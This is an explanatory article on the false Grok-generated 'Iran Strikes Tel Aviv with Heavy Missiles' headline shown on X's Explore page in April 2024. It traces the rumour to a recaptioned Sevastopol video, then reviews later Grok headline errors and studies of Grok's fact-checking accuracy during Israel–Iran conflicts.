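# Grok's false headline on X that Iran had struck Tel Aviv, April 2024

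## What did X show on 4 April 2024, and what had happened?

On Thursday 4 April 2024, the social platform X, called Twitter until 2023, displayed the headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles" among its trending news. Iran had not struck Tel Aviv or anywhere else in Israel. The headline had apparently come from Grok, an AI model that X had started using that day to write up the subjects its users were posting about. Elon Musk has owned X since October 2022, and his AI company, xAI, makes Grok.

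### The strike on Damascus and Iran's attack twelve days later

The claim was easy to believe that week. On 1 April Israel had bombed a consular building in Iran's embassy compound in Damascus, Syria. The strike killed 16 people, among them Mohammad Reza Zahedi, a senior commander in the Quds Force, the arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad. Iran vowed to retaliate, and the press soon ran many articles about what form the retaliation might take. Black Dot Research, a Singapore fact-checking group, came across the same false claim in local messaging groups. Its article *Has Iran attacked Tel Aviv with missile strikes?* said that such coverage made the claim "both alarming and plausible". Israel was on high alert and was scrambling GPS signals to confuse incoming missiles, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok Creates Bizarre Fake News About the Solar Eclipse*, published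 the following week.

Iran first attacked Israel directly on the night of 13–14 April, launching around 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles. Israel closed its airspace and the war cabinet met in Tel Aviv, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, April 13, 2024* (2024). Israel and its partners shot down most of the weapons. A US official said at least nine missiles reached two airbases and did minor damage.

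Iran's later attack does not make the headline correct, because the headline reported a missile strike on Tel Aviv as something that had already happened, nine days before Iran launched anything. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) came out on 15 April, just after the real attack, and still listed the headline among Grok's errors because there had been no Iranian attack when X showed it.

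### From a curation team to Grok

X's Explore page lists trending topics, which its software picks because many accounts are suddenly posting about them. For years the list was mostly names and phrases, and users often could not tell why a topic was trending. People had posted "why is this trending?" more than half a million times in a year, according to *Adding more context to trends*, the September 2020 post in which Twitter announced a remedy.

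Twitter's remedy was to pin a representative post to some trends and to add short descriptions of why a topic was trending. Its software and its curation team would choose the posts together. The company had designed the software to skip posts that looked like spam or came from accounts trying to manipulate the system. The curation team would write the descriptions, with clear sources and under its own guidelines. Twitter offered both in 17 countries.

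The team was older than its written explanations of trends, which began in 2020. Poynter (2015) had interviewed Twitter's director of curation, Andrew Fitzgerald, about Moments, a feature for which Twitter's staff picked out posts on the day's stories. In 2021 Twitter brought in two news agencies, the Associated Press and Reuters, to help the team add reliable context faster and on more subjects, at first only in English. The company most wanted that context where a conversation was growing quickly and might contain misleading information, which would have covered a rumour of missiles falling on Tel Aviv.

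Musk's purchase of the company ended the arrangement. On 4 November 2022, eight days into the new ownership, Twitter laid off roughly half of its 7,500 employees. *Elon Musk has laid off entire teams at Twitter, employees say* (Capelouto, 2022) cited multiple former employees who said that the curation team was among those cut. *Twitter Lays off Staff as Musk Blames Activists* (2022), a Reuters report in Al Majalla, found the same in posts by staff members, who described the team's job as "highlighting and contextualizing the best events and stories". The evidence that the team was cut therefore comes from people who lost their jobs, though nothing since has contradicted them. The team was separate from Twitter's moderation staff. Yoel Roth, then head of safety and integrity, said that the layoffs had cut only about 15% of the group that worked to stop misinformation. So the company kept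 most of the people who removed or restricted harmful posts but lost those who told readers what a trend was about.

A year later, in November 2023, xAI released Grok to subscribers of Premium+, X's most expensive plan, and advertised its real-time knowledge of the world through X as a "unique and fundamental advantage", according to DW's *Musk to integrate xAI startup with social media platform X* (2023). X then tried Grok on the curation team's old task. The trade news site Social Media Today described a test version of the Explore page in which Grok explained why topics were trending, and cautioned that the design might never go live. X did launch it, and shortly beforehand Social Media Today reported that the new page would carry overviews generated by Grok in real time, next to a "Live on X" box for live streams and audio chats. The site guessed that X mostly wanted to make more people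 aware of Grok.

The rollout began on 4 April, 17 months after the layoffs. Employees used to write a sourced line about a trend, but Grok now generated a headline and a paragraph from users' posts.

X warned readers that the text could be wrong. Later that month, PC Gamer's *Twitter users have been confusing Elon Musk's Grok AI with fake news* (2024) quoted the notice under Grok's reports: "Grok is an early feature and can make mistakes". The notice also encouraged readers to verify what they read, but it appeared below the text, so people saw the headline first. Such a notice offers little protection when the headline is breaking news, because a summary is of little use to a reader who still has to check whether a war has started.

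The new Explore page was part of a wider push that also opened the Grok chatbot to more subscribers. Engadget's *The Grok chatbot will soon be enabled for X Premium users* (2024) reported that on 26 March Musk had promised to add the chatbot "later this week" to the Premium plan, which cost $8 a month against $16 for Premium+. The change took slightly longer, and iPhone in Canada's *X Launches Grok AI Chatbot for Premium Subscribers* (2024) confirmed it on Friday 5 April, the day after the false headline. X gave chatbot users a blunter warning than the one on the news summaries, telling them that Grok might "confidently provide factually incorrect information" or "missummarize".

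### Who reported it, and who saw the page

The earliest known report came from the news site Mashable, and most later accounts seem to trace back to it. Nieman Lab's *Elon Musk’s X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel*, a short item of 7 April, relayed the opening of Mashable's article. According to that account, the story ran on X's "front page" or main feed, Explore promoted it on the first day of its updated version, and Grok had "apparently" generated it. Mashable also had a screenshot, which the caption credits to Mashable and dates to 4 April 2024.

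Gizmodo followed in the week of 8 April with an article mainly about a different error, in which Grok had turned jokes about that Monday's solar eclipse into a news story. The article quoted the eclipse item at length, along with the posts that had apparently prompted it, which suggests that the reporter had seen the item directly. It mentioned the Iran headline only in passing and did not say where it had been seen or by whom.

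By 11 April the story had reached broadcasters. France 24's *Musk’s X publishes fake news headline on Iran-Israel* (2024) said that verified users, meaning accounts with a blue check mark, had shared a fake story that Grok then picked up. In *No, Iran has not started attacking Tel Aviv*, written for the broadcaster Euronews, Thomas (2024) traced a video circulating with the rumour to a Ukrainian strike on Sevastopol, in Crimea, but relied on unnamed "other fact-checkers" for the account of X's role. Four days later, The Decoder gave the headline as "Iran attacks Tel Aviv with heavy missiles". X had used a different verb, which a writer looking at the page would probably have kept, although The Decoder is a German outlet and may have mistranslated it.

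The episode is also *Incident 719* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI. The entry relies on a single report, from Mashable, so it does not independently confirm what happened. It also states as fact that Grok generated the headline, whereas Mashable wrote that Grok "apparently" did.

A fair number of outlets carried the story, but the first-hand record behind their reports is one screenshot from one newsroom. The screenshot is good evidence of the headline's wording and date, and no one has reported X disputing either. That Grok wrote the headline is an inference, though a strong one, because X had just put Grok in charge of writing text for that page and the same feature produced other false headlines in the following weeks. Thomas was right to keep the "apparently". By early 2025 most coverage had dropped that caution, and the Columbia Journalism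 Review listed the Iran story among the false stories that Grok's summaries had generated and promoted.

### How many people could have seen it

The accounts disagree about who had access to the page. Mashable's phrase "front page" suggests that the headline was shown to everyone. iPhone in Canada wrote on 5 April that X was now using Grok to give customized news to all users, who would find it by tapping the search button in the sidebar. By that account, the headline had a large potential audience, but users had to leave the main feed to see it.

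Gizmodo described a much smaller audience. Its eclipse article referred to a headline "available to Grok subscribers", and its later list of errors, *The Most Embarrassing Blunders From Elon Musk’s Attempt at AI-Generated News*, said the summaries replaced the trending section for paying users. Quartz ran the same text as that list, so the two count as one source. When X formally announced the summaries as Stories on 3 May, it offered them only to premium subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s X to Summarize News Events Using Grok AI* (2024).

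The size of the headline's possible audience depends on which version is right. According to Social Media Today (2024), fewer than 1% of X's users paid for the basic Premium plan in late March, and fewer still paid for Premium+. If only subscribers could see Grok's headlines, the possible audience was less than a hundredth of what "front page" implies. Premium subscribers did not yet have the chatbot on 4 April, so if X tied the summaries to chatbot access, only Premium+ accounts would have seen the headline that day.

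Neither side's evidence is strong. iPhone in Canada had evidently tried the chatbot on a Premium account, which would have shown the summaries whether or not X was showing them to everyone else. Gizmodo's descriptions date from 8 April and after, and Bloomberg's from May, so they establish little about the first day. The reports could all be accurate if X opened the page to everyone and then restricted it, or released it to a mix of accounts, but nobody has documented either.

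X holds the information on how many people saw the headline, how long it stayed up and whether an employee took it down, but none of this has come to light, nor has any statement by X about the headline. In May, a month later, Musk discussed the feature in an email to the technology newsletter Big Technology, whose writer had complained that Grok summarized a *Time* article without linking to it. Big Technology's *Elon Musk's Plan For AI News* reported that Musk promised better citations and wanted to build a product that synthesizes news and social media reaction in real time.

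The AI Incident Database entry lists X's users, Israelis, Iranians and the general public as allegedly harmed, but describes no particular injury to any of them. No report has surfaced of people running to shelters, markets moving or any government reacting because of what X displayed.

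## How did a rumour become a headline?

The false headline began with a ten-second video from a different war. On the night of 23–24 March 2024, Ukraine fired missiles at Russian warships and naval facilities in Sevastopol, a port in Russian-occupied Crimea. Crimean Wind, a channel on the messaging app Telegram, soon posted footage of the explosions, and the Indian fact-checking site BOOM later traced the clip to that channel. An X account called OSINTtechnical also posted the footage, with a caption naming Sevastopol. Less than two weeks later, other X accounts were posting ten seconds of it and saying it showed Iran bombarding Tel Aviv.

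Someone wrote a new caption for the clip, other accounts pasted the caption, X's software registered a trend, Grok wrote a headline and a summary, and X displayed them. Outsiders could see the posts and the headline. What happened in between is inferred, mostly by Mashable, and some of it is unknown.

### The video and its caption

The video was clearly filmed in Sevastopol. The fact-checking team of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, searched for matching images and found longer versions published in late March. EBU Spotlight's *Video claiming to show Iranian attack on Tel Aviv is from Ukraine* identifies a 74-second version from *The Telegraph* that contains the whole clip. WE News' *Fact check* adds evidence that does not rely on captions. At 58 seconds, the camera pans right to a row of buildings that match satellite images of Nikolaya Muzyki Street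 in Sevastopol.

The clip kept circulating after the fact-checks. Full Fact's *Video does not show Tel Aviv ‘burning’ after Iran missile strike* found it in mid-April on Threads, Meta's rival to X, where a post with more than 1,300 likes presented it as the result of Iran's real attack. Full Fact found no evidence that the attack had hit any buildings in Tel Aviv.

The caption is more important for explaining the headline. EBU Spotlight found the clip on an X account that offered "breaking news alerts from India" and posted mainly in Hindi, an unlikely source for an eyewitness account from Tel Aviv. The account said Iran had started to attack the city "with heavy missiles" and added, "fires of hell are burning, several buildings destroyed".

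Other accounts posted the same sentence. The Quint's *No, This Video Does Not Show Iran Attacking Israel's Tel Aviv With* reproduces it almost word for word, as does Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024). The spelling of "TelAviv" suggests copying. EBU Spotlight documented a version with the hashtag "#TelAviv", which has no space. The version in Check Your Fact has no hash sign but still runs the two words together, as if somebody had pasted the text and lightly edited it.

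Looser versions also circulated. Adhikari (2024), writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, recorded one from an X post that its author or X had since deleted. *Misidentified Video* (Karađuz, 2024) quoted a Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian version from Facebook posts of 5 and 6 April, with "heavy rockets" in the English translation. Black Dot Research saw a Telegram channel named "WW3INFO" spreading the claim widely.

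The English versions compare with X's headline as follows.

| Documented by | Date of the post | Words for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| WE News | 4 April | "Iran has started to attack Israeli-occupied Tel Aviv with missiles" |
| EBU Spotlight | 5 April | "#Iran has started to attack israeli occupied #TelAviv with heavy missiles" |
| Adhikari | Not given | "Iran started attack Tel Aviv with heavy missiles" |
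| BOOM | Not given | "bombs with heavy missiles going off Tel Aviv" |
| Mashable (the headline on X) | 4 April | "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles" |

The headline has the same attacker, city and weapon as the captions, and both describe the missiles as "heavy". Reporters normally write of ballistic or cruise missiles, so "heavy missiles" is unusual. Two texts about the same event will share a subject even if neither derives from the other, but they are much less likely to share an unusual phrase by chance.

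The videos were circulating on 4 April, the date on Mashable's screenshot of the headline. The post in WE News, which carries nearly the same caption, dates from that day, and France 24 also says the sharing began then. EBU Spotlight has the videos emerging on 5 April, which would put the headline before the rumour, but a one-day gap between fact-checkers means little here. Check Your Fact dates OSINTtechnical's original Sevastopol post to 23 March, for example, while Adhikari dates it to 24 March.

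### From copied posts to a trend

France 24 attributed the sharing to verified users, who by 2024 were mostly people paying for a Premium account. That is less certain than the copying itself, because the fact-checks quote the posts but do not record which accounts had check marks, and nobody has published a count. One post gained more than 184,000 views, according to Adhikari, though many of those may have come after the headline appeared.

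Thomas relayed other fact-checkers' view that X's algorithm had apparently detected more and more accounts sharing the video. This is a safe inference, since trending lists generally work that way, but it leaves out the details that would explain the failure. Outsiders do not know how many posts it took, how quickly they arrived, whether the software gave less weight to accounts posting identical text, or whether the spam filter that Twitter described in 2020 was still running.

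If the software did pick out the rumour, it worked correctly, because trending topics show what people are discussing, and many people on X were discussing missiles in Tel Aviv. The error came in the next step, when text meant to explain the trend reported the rumour as a real event.

The claim that Grok wrote this text is also an inference. Thomas writes that Grok "supposedly" devised the headline and a few lines of context from the posts. Only the last step, the display on X, was directly observed, and Mashable's screenshot shows it. No account mentions an employee reading the text before it went up, and X no longer had a curation team to do so.

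X also carried posts that identified the video correctly. OSINTtechnical's post from March was still on the platform and named the right city. Check Your Fact quotes another post, by Shayan Sardarizadeh of the BBC's verification team, who wrote that the video showed Sevastopol and that people were sharing it "tonight" with false claims. Sardarizadeh may have posted this after Grok wrote the headline. The March post came well before the headline, but a system would have had to compare the videos to link that post to the false ones, because the captions had nothing in common.

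### Did Grok make it up?

Many descriptions of the episode imply that Grok invented the attack. The AI Incident Database, for example, titles its entry "Grok AI on X Created and Promoted False Iran Missile Strike News". "Created" could mean two quite different failures.

A language model hallucinates when it produces a statement that its source material doesn't support. Grok would have hallucinated if it had written that missiles had hit Tel Aviv when the posts were about Israel jamming GPS signals, for example. A summary is faithful if it matches its sources, even if they are wrong. If the posts falsely claim that missiles have hit Tel Aviv, a summary that repeats the claim is still faithful to them.

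The evidence favours a faithful summary of false posts. Everything in the headline's seven words has a counterpart in the captions, including "heavy".

The dates leave a gap in this argument. The only caption dated to 4 April reads "with missiles", without "heavy", and the dated posts that include "heavy" come from 5 April, so the word could have spread from X's headline into later posts. That is unlikely, because people copying the headline would probably have kept its verb, "strikes", and none of the captions in the table uses it. WE News also prints its caption in tidier spelling than the other copies, so it may not have reproduced the post exactly. Most likely somebody had already posted the "heavy missiles" version on 4 April and no fact-checker recorded it.

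Grok still presented the captions, which were claims by strangers, as news from X itself. One copy of the post, cited by Check Your Fact, ended with the words "Unverified Source" and "Is This Real ?". It dates from 5 April, so it was probably not among the posts behind the headline, but it shows that some of the people spreading the rumour doubted it. Grok could have written "Users claim that Iran has struck Tel Aviv", which would have been true and just as faithful to the posts.

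This verdict covers only the headline. The fact-checks do not reproduce the few lines of summary beneath it. If those lines included a death toll or a statement from an Israeli official that appeared in no post, Grok also hallucinated. Nobody can say how much Grok added without the full text and the posts that went into it.

A common defence against hallucination is to compare a model's output with its sources and reject whatever they do not support. This would not have caught the Tel Aviv headline, because the posts Grok used as sources supported it. Preventing the error would have required checking whether those posts were true.

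### News from posts alone

Musk told Big Technology in early May 2024 that Grok's news feature would not look at the text of articles. "It's summarizing what people say on X," he wrote. It sometimes analysed tens of thousands of posts for one summary. Igor Babuschkin, a member of xAI's technical staff, described the aim as "making Grok understand the news purely from what is posted on X". The design they described fits what happened, though neither was talking about the Iran headline and the system may have changed since 4 April.

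There is a reasonable case for summarising news from posts on X. People at the scene often post before any reporter has written an article, and tens of thousands of posts can hold more detail and a wider range of opinion than a newsroom could collect in the same time. Musk wanted readers to be able to learn more by chatting with Grok. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok Will Get All Its News From X*, though otherwise sceptical, granted that such summaries could help new users, who often feel that they have arrived in the middle of a story.

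Musk also promised that a summary would update as more information became available, with the goal of "maximally accurate and timely information, citing the most significant sources". Updating is an advantage over a printed story, but it helps less with a report of missiles falling on a city, because readers may act on the first version and the posts that arrive in the next few minutes may only repeat the rumour.

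Citations would probably have helped more. Musk conceded that Grok needed to get much better at showing the relevant posts, and Babuschkin said his team was working on reliably capturing where information came from, but the feature was already writing headlines. A reader who could see that the Tel Aviv story rested on an alerts account from India and a ten-second clip would have had good reason to doubt it.

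Gizmodo objected that X is full of sarcasm and misinformation, and that a system using only X posts would absorb both. It also doubted that Grok could accurately cite an article it had never read. Babuschkin replied that people on X discuss the news, so Grok picks up references to news outlets from their posts. That works for stories that outlets have covered, but a false story has no coverage to discuss, and a system that uses only posts may not detect that coverage is missing. A missile strike on Tel Aviv would have been the top story at every news agency in the world within minutes. On the evening of 4 April, the lack of such reports was the best available evidence against the rumour, but the design Musk described had no direct way to use it.

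Publishers had a separate complaint about money. Big Technology noted that building summaries from posts could give X some distance from the copyright lawsuits then facing AI companies; eight newspapers had sued OpenAI and Microsoft that week. Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, thought that using commentary to summarize the original work was "a bit too cute by half". Her objection is about who earns from the news rather than whether it is true, but the two issues overlap because a prominent link to an article also lets readers check the summary.

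### Why many posts can be weak evidence

Tens of thousands of posts can be much stronger evidence if the people posting found something out for themselves than if they repeated each other. A small calculation illustrates how large the difference can be. It does not describe Grok's method, which xAI has not explained in such detail.

Suppose that, before reading any posts, there is a 1% chance that Iran has just struck Tel Aviv, which is odds of 1 to 99, and that each report is three times as likely to appear if the attack is real as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, each independent report triples the odds.

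One report moves the odds to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. Five independent reports raise it to about 71%. Ten multiply the original odds by 3^10, or 59,049, and raise the probability to about 99.8%. Many independent witnesses can therefore justify near certainty even if none is very reliable, which is the best argument for reading thousands of posts.

Now suppose that one person writes a report and nine others paste it without checking. The nine copies would have appeared whether or not the attack was real, so they don't change the odds. The probability stays at about 3%, however many copies there are. A system that counted the ten posts as ten independent reports would put it at 99.8%.

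Real posts lie between these extremes. Some people check before they share, which gives their copies a little weight. The 1% may also be too low, since Iran had promised to retaliate and many people expected an attack. If we start from 10% instead, one report and its copies raise the probability to 25%, which is still far too low for a headline. But fear of an attack also made the false claim easier to share. If false reports of an attack are more common in a tense week, each report is weaker evidence that the attack has happened.

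The posts about Tel Aviv were mostly copied. They repeated the same sentence, sometimes with the same missing space, and fact-checkers kept finding the same ten seconds of video. If missiles had destroyed several buildings in a large city, residents would have filmed the fires from hundreds of windows and described them in their own words, often in Hebrew.

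## Did the feature keep making such errors?

X's Explore page kept displaying false headlines for at least five months. Reporters documented about a dozen between April and September 2024, but most had a different cause from the one about Tel Aviv. In May, Social Media Today pointed out that a summary built on posts is reliable only if the posts are accurate and the system interprets them correctly. On 4 April, the posts were false and Grok apparently restated them as written. In many later cases, Grok misread posts that would not have misled a human reader.

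### Jokes read literally

During the solar eclipse of 8 April 2024, users joked about why the sun had "disappeared". The Decoder reported that Grok turned the jokes into a report that the sun's "odd behavior" had surprised experts. Users also joked that the mayor of New York would send thousands of police officers into the subway to shoot an earthquake before it happened again, and Grok turned that into a news item too.

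The next case was more serious because it accused a real person of a crime. Klay Thompson, then a guard for the Golden State Warriors, missed all ten of his shots in a loss to the Sacramento Kings. In basketball slang, a bad miss is a brick, and users posted that Thompson had been shooting bricks. Grok wrote that Thompson had been accused of vandalizing houses in Sacramento with bricks, and the story was fifth on X's trending list when Engadget's *X's AI bot is so dumb it can't tell the difference* (2024) covered it.

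Grok also added that windows were shattered, the authorities were investigating, the community was shaken, no injuries were reported, and Thompson had not yet issued a statement. Nothing in a post about missed shots supports these details, so the Thompson story was a hallucination as well as a misreading. Grok probably supplied them because news reports about vandalism usually include them.

Basketball fans responded with posts that sarcastically "verified" the story. Engadget took this as mocking X's notice, which asked readers to verify Grok's output. The sarcastic posts could also have made the error worse. If Grok updates a story from new posts, they would have become part of its source material, though nobody has shown that this happened.

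On 13 July 2024, the day a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a rally, Grok falsely reported that Vice President Kamala Harris had been shot. The Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk Wants His AI Bot to Deliver the News* (2024) traced the error to users' sarcastic posts about President Joe Biden, who had earlier mixed up Trump's and Harris's names. Another headline that weekend read "Actor 'Home Alone 2' Shot at Trump Rally?" Some users had mentioned Trump's cameo in that film, but Grok failed to identify him as the actor.

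A system better at recognising humour would have avoided all of these headlines but would still have produced the one about Tel Aviv, because the people who posted about missiles were not joking.

### Forgeries and rumours

The errors most like the Iran headline came from posts that made false claims in earnest. Before the authorities identified the gunman who attacked Trump, Grok named the wrong man and described him as a member of antifa, a loose far-left network. As with Tel Aviv, rumours were spreading before the facts were known, and Grok presented one as news.

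Two other false headlines began with forgeries, according to AllSides, a US company that rates the political leanings of news outlets. On 23 July a fake announcement of former president Jimmy Carter's death spread on social media, and X displayed the death as news. On 26 August X displayed the headline "Lowe's CEO urges conservatives to shop at Home Depot". Somebody had doctored a screenshot of a television broadcast to attribute the remark to Marvin Ellison, who runs the home-improvement chain Lowe's. The company said it was false.

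Grok may have summarised the posts faithfully in both cases, as it apparently did on 4 April. Unlike the posts about Tel Aviv, the forgeries named a source, so a reporter could have settled the matter in minutes by ringing Lowe's or Carter's office. A missile strike on a large city is also easy to check, but in other ways.

AllSides also wrote that X's headline helped spread the news of Carter's supposed death. This is plausible, since a headline from X looks more authoritative than a stranger's post, but nobody has measured how many people learned of it from the headline rather than from other users.

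### Disputed readings stated as fact

In July 2024, X displayed the headline "Biden Mistakenly Kisses Another Woman" above posts of a video that does not show a kiss. On 11 September, the anniversary of the 2001 attacks, Biden briefly put on a "Trump 2024" hat during a friendly exchange with a Trump supporter, and X announced on its Explore page that he had endorsed Trump. Biden's team said the gesture was meant to show unity, and there is no evidence of a formal endorsement.

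The Tel Aviv posts used footage from another country, whereas these headlines started from real footage of the events being discussed. Some users drew a partisan conclusion from a few seconds of that footage, and Grok reported their conclusion instead of what the video showed.

Another headline that July stated as fact that Biden had suffered a medical emergency in Las Vegas. Reports of the emergency relied on anonymous sources, and Grok's summary called them "unconfirmed", but the headline, which is the line most people read, left out that caution. Even with a similar caution in its summary, the Tel Aviv headline would still have led its readers to believe that Iran had attacked.

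Two more false headlines are harder to classify. The Wall Street Journal reported that Grok declared Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, the winner of a presidential debate he had not taken part in, apparently because users had mentioned him. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Grok also wrote that India's government had ejected Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The Review did not explain how the error arose.

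### Stories and its disclaimer

X formally launched the feature on 3 May 2024, in the middle of this run of errors. Blaze Media's *X launches Stories feature* quotes the engineering team's announcement, which described "Stories on X" as "curated by @grok" and limited it to Premium subscribers using the website or an iPhone. GadgetBlog's *X is using Grok to publish AI-generated news summaries*, a repost of Engadget's launch report, mentions early stories on conventional news (Apple's earnings and aid to Ukraine), but also "Musk, Experts Debate National Debt", a summary of a conversation on X that Musk had taken part in.

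When the feature launched, X dropped the words "early feature" from the disclaimer and described each story as "a summary of posts on X" that "may evolve over time". The disclaimer still warned that Grok could make mistakes and asked readers to verify its output. The new wording was an improvement, because it would have told anyone who read it under the Tel Aviv headline that the source was other users, but X still placed it beneath the summary.

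The phrase "may evolve over time" also applied to corrections made without notice. X's headline about Carter's death stayed up for about an hour before a new one replaced it, with no note that the first had been false. Readers who returned to the page could see that the story had changed, but those who didn't would not have learned from it that Carter was alive. Newspapers publish correction notices partly to reach such readers.

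X did not respond when The Wall Street Journal asked about Grok's headlines. The newspaper also spoke to Evan Hansen, who had worked on trend summaries at Twitter until the 2022 layoffs. Hansen said that Twitter was already experimenting with AI-written summaries before Musk bought the company, but that people still had to check them. X therefore had the option in 2024 of combining Grok with human checks.

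### How often was Grok wrong?

Nobody outside X can tell how often the feature made such errors. Reporters collected these headlines because they were false, and X has not published how many stories Grok wrote over the same months. A dozen errors would be alarming among a few hundred stories but unremarkable among tens of thousands.

The collection is also skewed. Most of the cases involve American politicians and celebrities, and many are funny. If Grok had misstated a company's profits or the result of a local election in Brazil, an American technology reporter would have been much less likely to hear of it. The true number of errors is therefore higher than the documented number, but by an unknown amount.

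The Wall Street Journal wrote that Grok summarized some news accurately and that the technology might hold promise. It also noted that users of Meta's Threads complained that it was slower than X to show information about the attack on Trump.

### The feature in 2026

In its documentation for software developers, X now calls these stories News. Developers can retrieve each story's headline, summary, one-sentence "hook" and list of related posts. The example in the documentation, from November 2025, is about a fall in the share price of the technology company Nebius and lists ten posts. The list partly fulfils Musk's 2024 promise of citations, but it does not show which post supports which figure.

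The example still has the 2024 disclaimer, word for word, which suggests that Grok was still summarizing posts in late 2025. The Nebius summary gives revenue, losses and analysts' price targets, which Grok could have taken from an article or from posts by users who had read one. No available source says whether Grok now reads articles for these stories.

It is also unclear who sees them. AllSides reported in 2024 that users needed a paid plan, and nothing more recent confirms or contradicts this. X's help page on Explore does not mention Grok. Its page on trends is out of date. In September 2026 the page still included the line "We manually monitor Trends" and mentioned Moments, which X had shut down in 2022. X also has a newer product that is easy to confuse with News. Roth, in *X is going to let Grok curate your timeline*, describes topic feeds for Premium subscribers in which Grok selects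 posts.

No source has tested whether newer versions of Grok write fewer false headlines. The best-known ones date from 2024, but that may only mean that reporters lost interest once the feature was no longer new. In *Why Grok Powers the Best Disinformation Checker*, the commentator Rod Trent reports that Grok 4.20 scored 83% on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that measures how consistently a model avoids making up an answer when it lacks the correct one. The next model scored 74%. A model that makes up less should be less likely to add a police investigation to a story about missed shots. The score has little bearing on the Tel Aviv error, though, because Grok probably didn't make anything up in that case.

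### Grok's answers during the Iran wars

By 2025 most criticism of Grok concerned a different function. Since March of that year, users have been able to tag Grok under any post to ask whether the post is true, and Grok replies in public. Unlike these replies, the text X displays on the Explore page is not requested by any user.

The audiences differ too. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the first three months and found that Grok's replies typically reached only small audiences. One wrong reply therefore does less damage than one wrong headline, but a viral post can attract hundreds of replies.

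When Israel and Iran went to war in June 2025, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, collected Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June. Grok published about 450,000 posts in those four days, and DFRLab used another AI model, GPT-4.1, to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* reports that almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification. Its evidence on accuracy comes from a few widely shared posts, and DFRLab did not mark all 130,000 as right or wrong.

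An AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly Ben Gurion near Tel Aviv, gained more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and received 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Grok sometimes affirmed and denied the damage within the same minute, and in some replies it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

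The Community Note helped. Grok began citing it within about a minute of the note's earliest known appearance and used it 67 times to call the video inauthentic, though some later replies still treated the footage as real.

Another fake video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok called it authentic in several replies, citing accurate reporting by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. This suggests that reading articles may not be enough to fix Grok's news summaries. The lack of news reports on 4 April 2024 was evidence against the rumour, but in June 2025 Iran really was firing missiles at Israel, and accurate reports of the attacks made the fake video more credible.

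DFRLab also found a case that Grok handled well. In a post seen more than four million times, a user claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli asset living safely in Israel. The user had earlier published the same claim as an April Fool's joke. In more than 170 replies, Grok consistently answered that it could not verify the claim, which would also have been the right answer about missiles in Tel Aviv on 4 April.

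Grok's errors resumed on a larger scale after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Ireland's public broadcaster, RTÉ, reported in *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* that mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million that day from a daily average of 1.27 million. On 5 March Musk encouraged users to fact-check any post with Grok. Three days later an account shared footage of a fire at Glasgow's Central Station and said it showed Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. Grok first repeated the false claim, then wrongly identified the footage as a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024.

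ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* describes an AI-generated video of missiles raining down on Israel. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes and gave a date when asked in English, but linked it to Gaza when asked in Arabic.

Grok also denied real events. It identified footage of fires in Tehran as a 2017 wildfire in California, and kept doing so after Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told it to follow the Community Note. After a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 160 people, Grok said in some replies that footage of the aftermath was from Kabul and in others that it was from Peshawar, Pakistan. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) documents three conflicting locations for one video of the attack. Such denials can do as much harm as false alarms, because some users were already dismissing the footage as propaganda.

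### Grok's answers at scale

The wartime cases, like the collected headlines, are a biased sample because reporters chose them for Grok's errors. The best corrective is *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which gathered 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI service, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%.

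Those figures are better than they look, because the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. Many posts are hard to classify as true or false, so even a very good system would score well below 100%. The versions of Grok offered directly to developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did.

The September 2026 revision of *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which covers 1,555,275 requests, further narrows the gap between Grok and professional fact-checkers. In a comparison of verdicts on 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

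In a less favourable comparison from the same research, Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading, as Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*

All of these rates combine breaking news with claims about which there is already plenty of evidence, so Grok could do much worse in the first hours of a war. Mantzarlis (2026) takes roughly this view in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, arguing that Grok's assessments may be more right than wrong at scale, but that trusting it on fast-moving news and images of conflict is a bad idea.

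Part of the reason is that Grok usually has to answer without the kind of human correction that improved its replies about the airport video. Wack and Warren studied requests from January and February 2026 and found that Grok typically replied in 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts that users asked about ever carried a visible Community Note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request.

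Such corrections may also be getting rarer. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on Community Notes activity after users could tag Grok. In the first three months, users requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than expected from the earlier trend.

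## What are the risks of automated news summaries, and which safeguards help?

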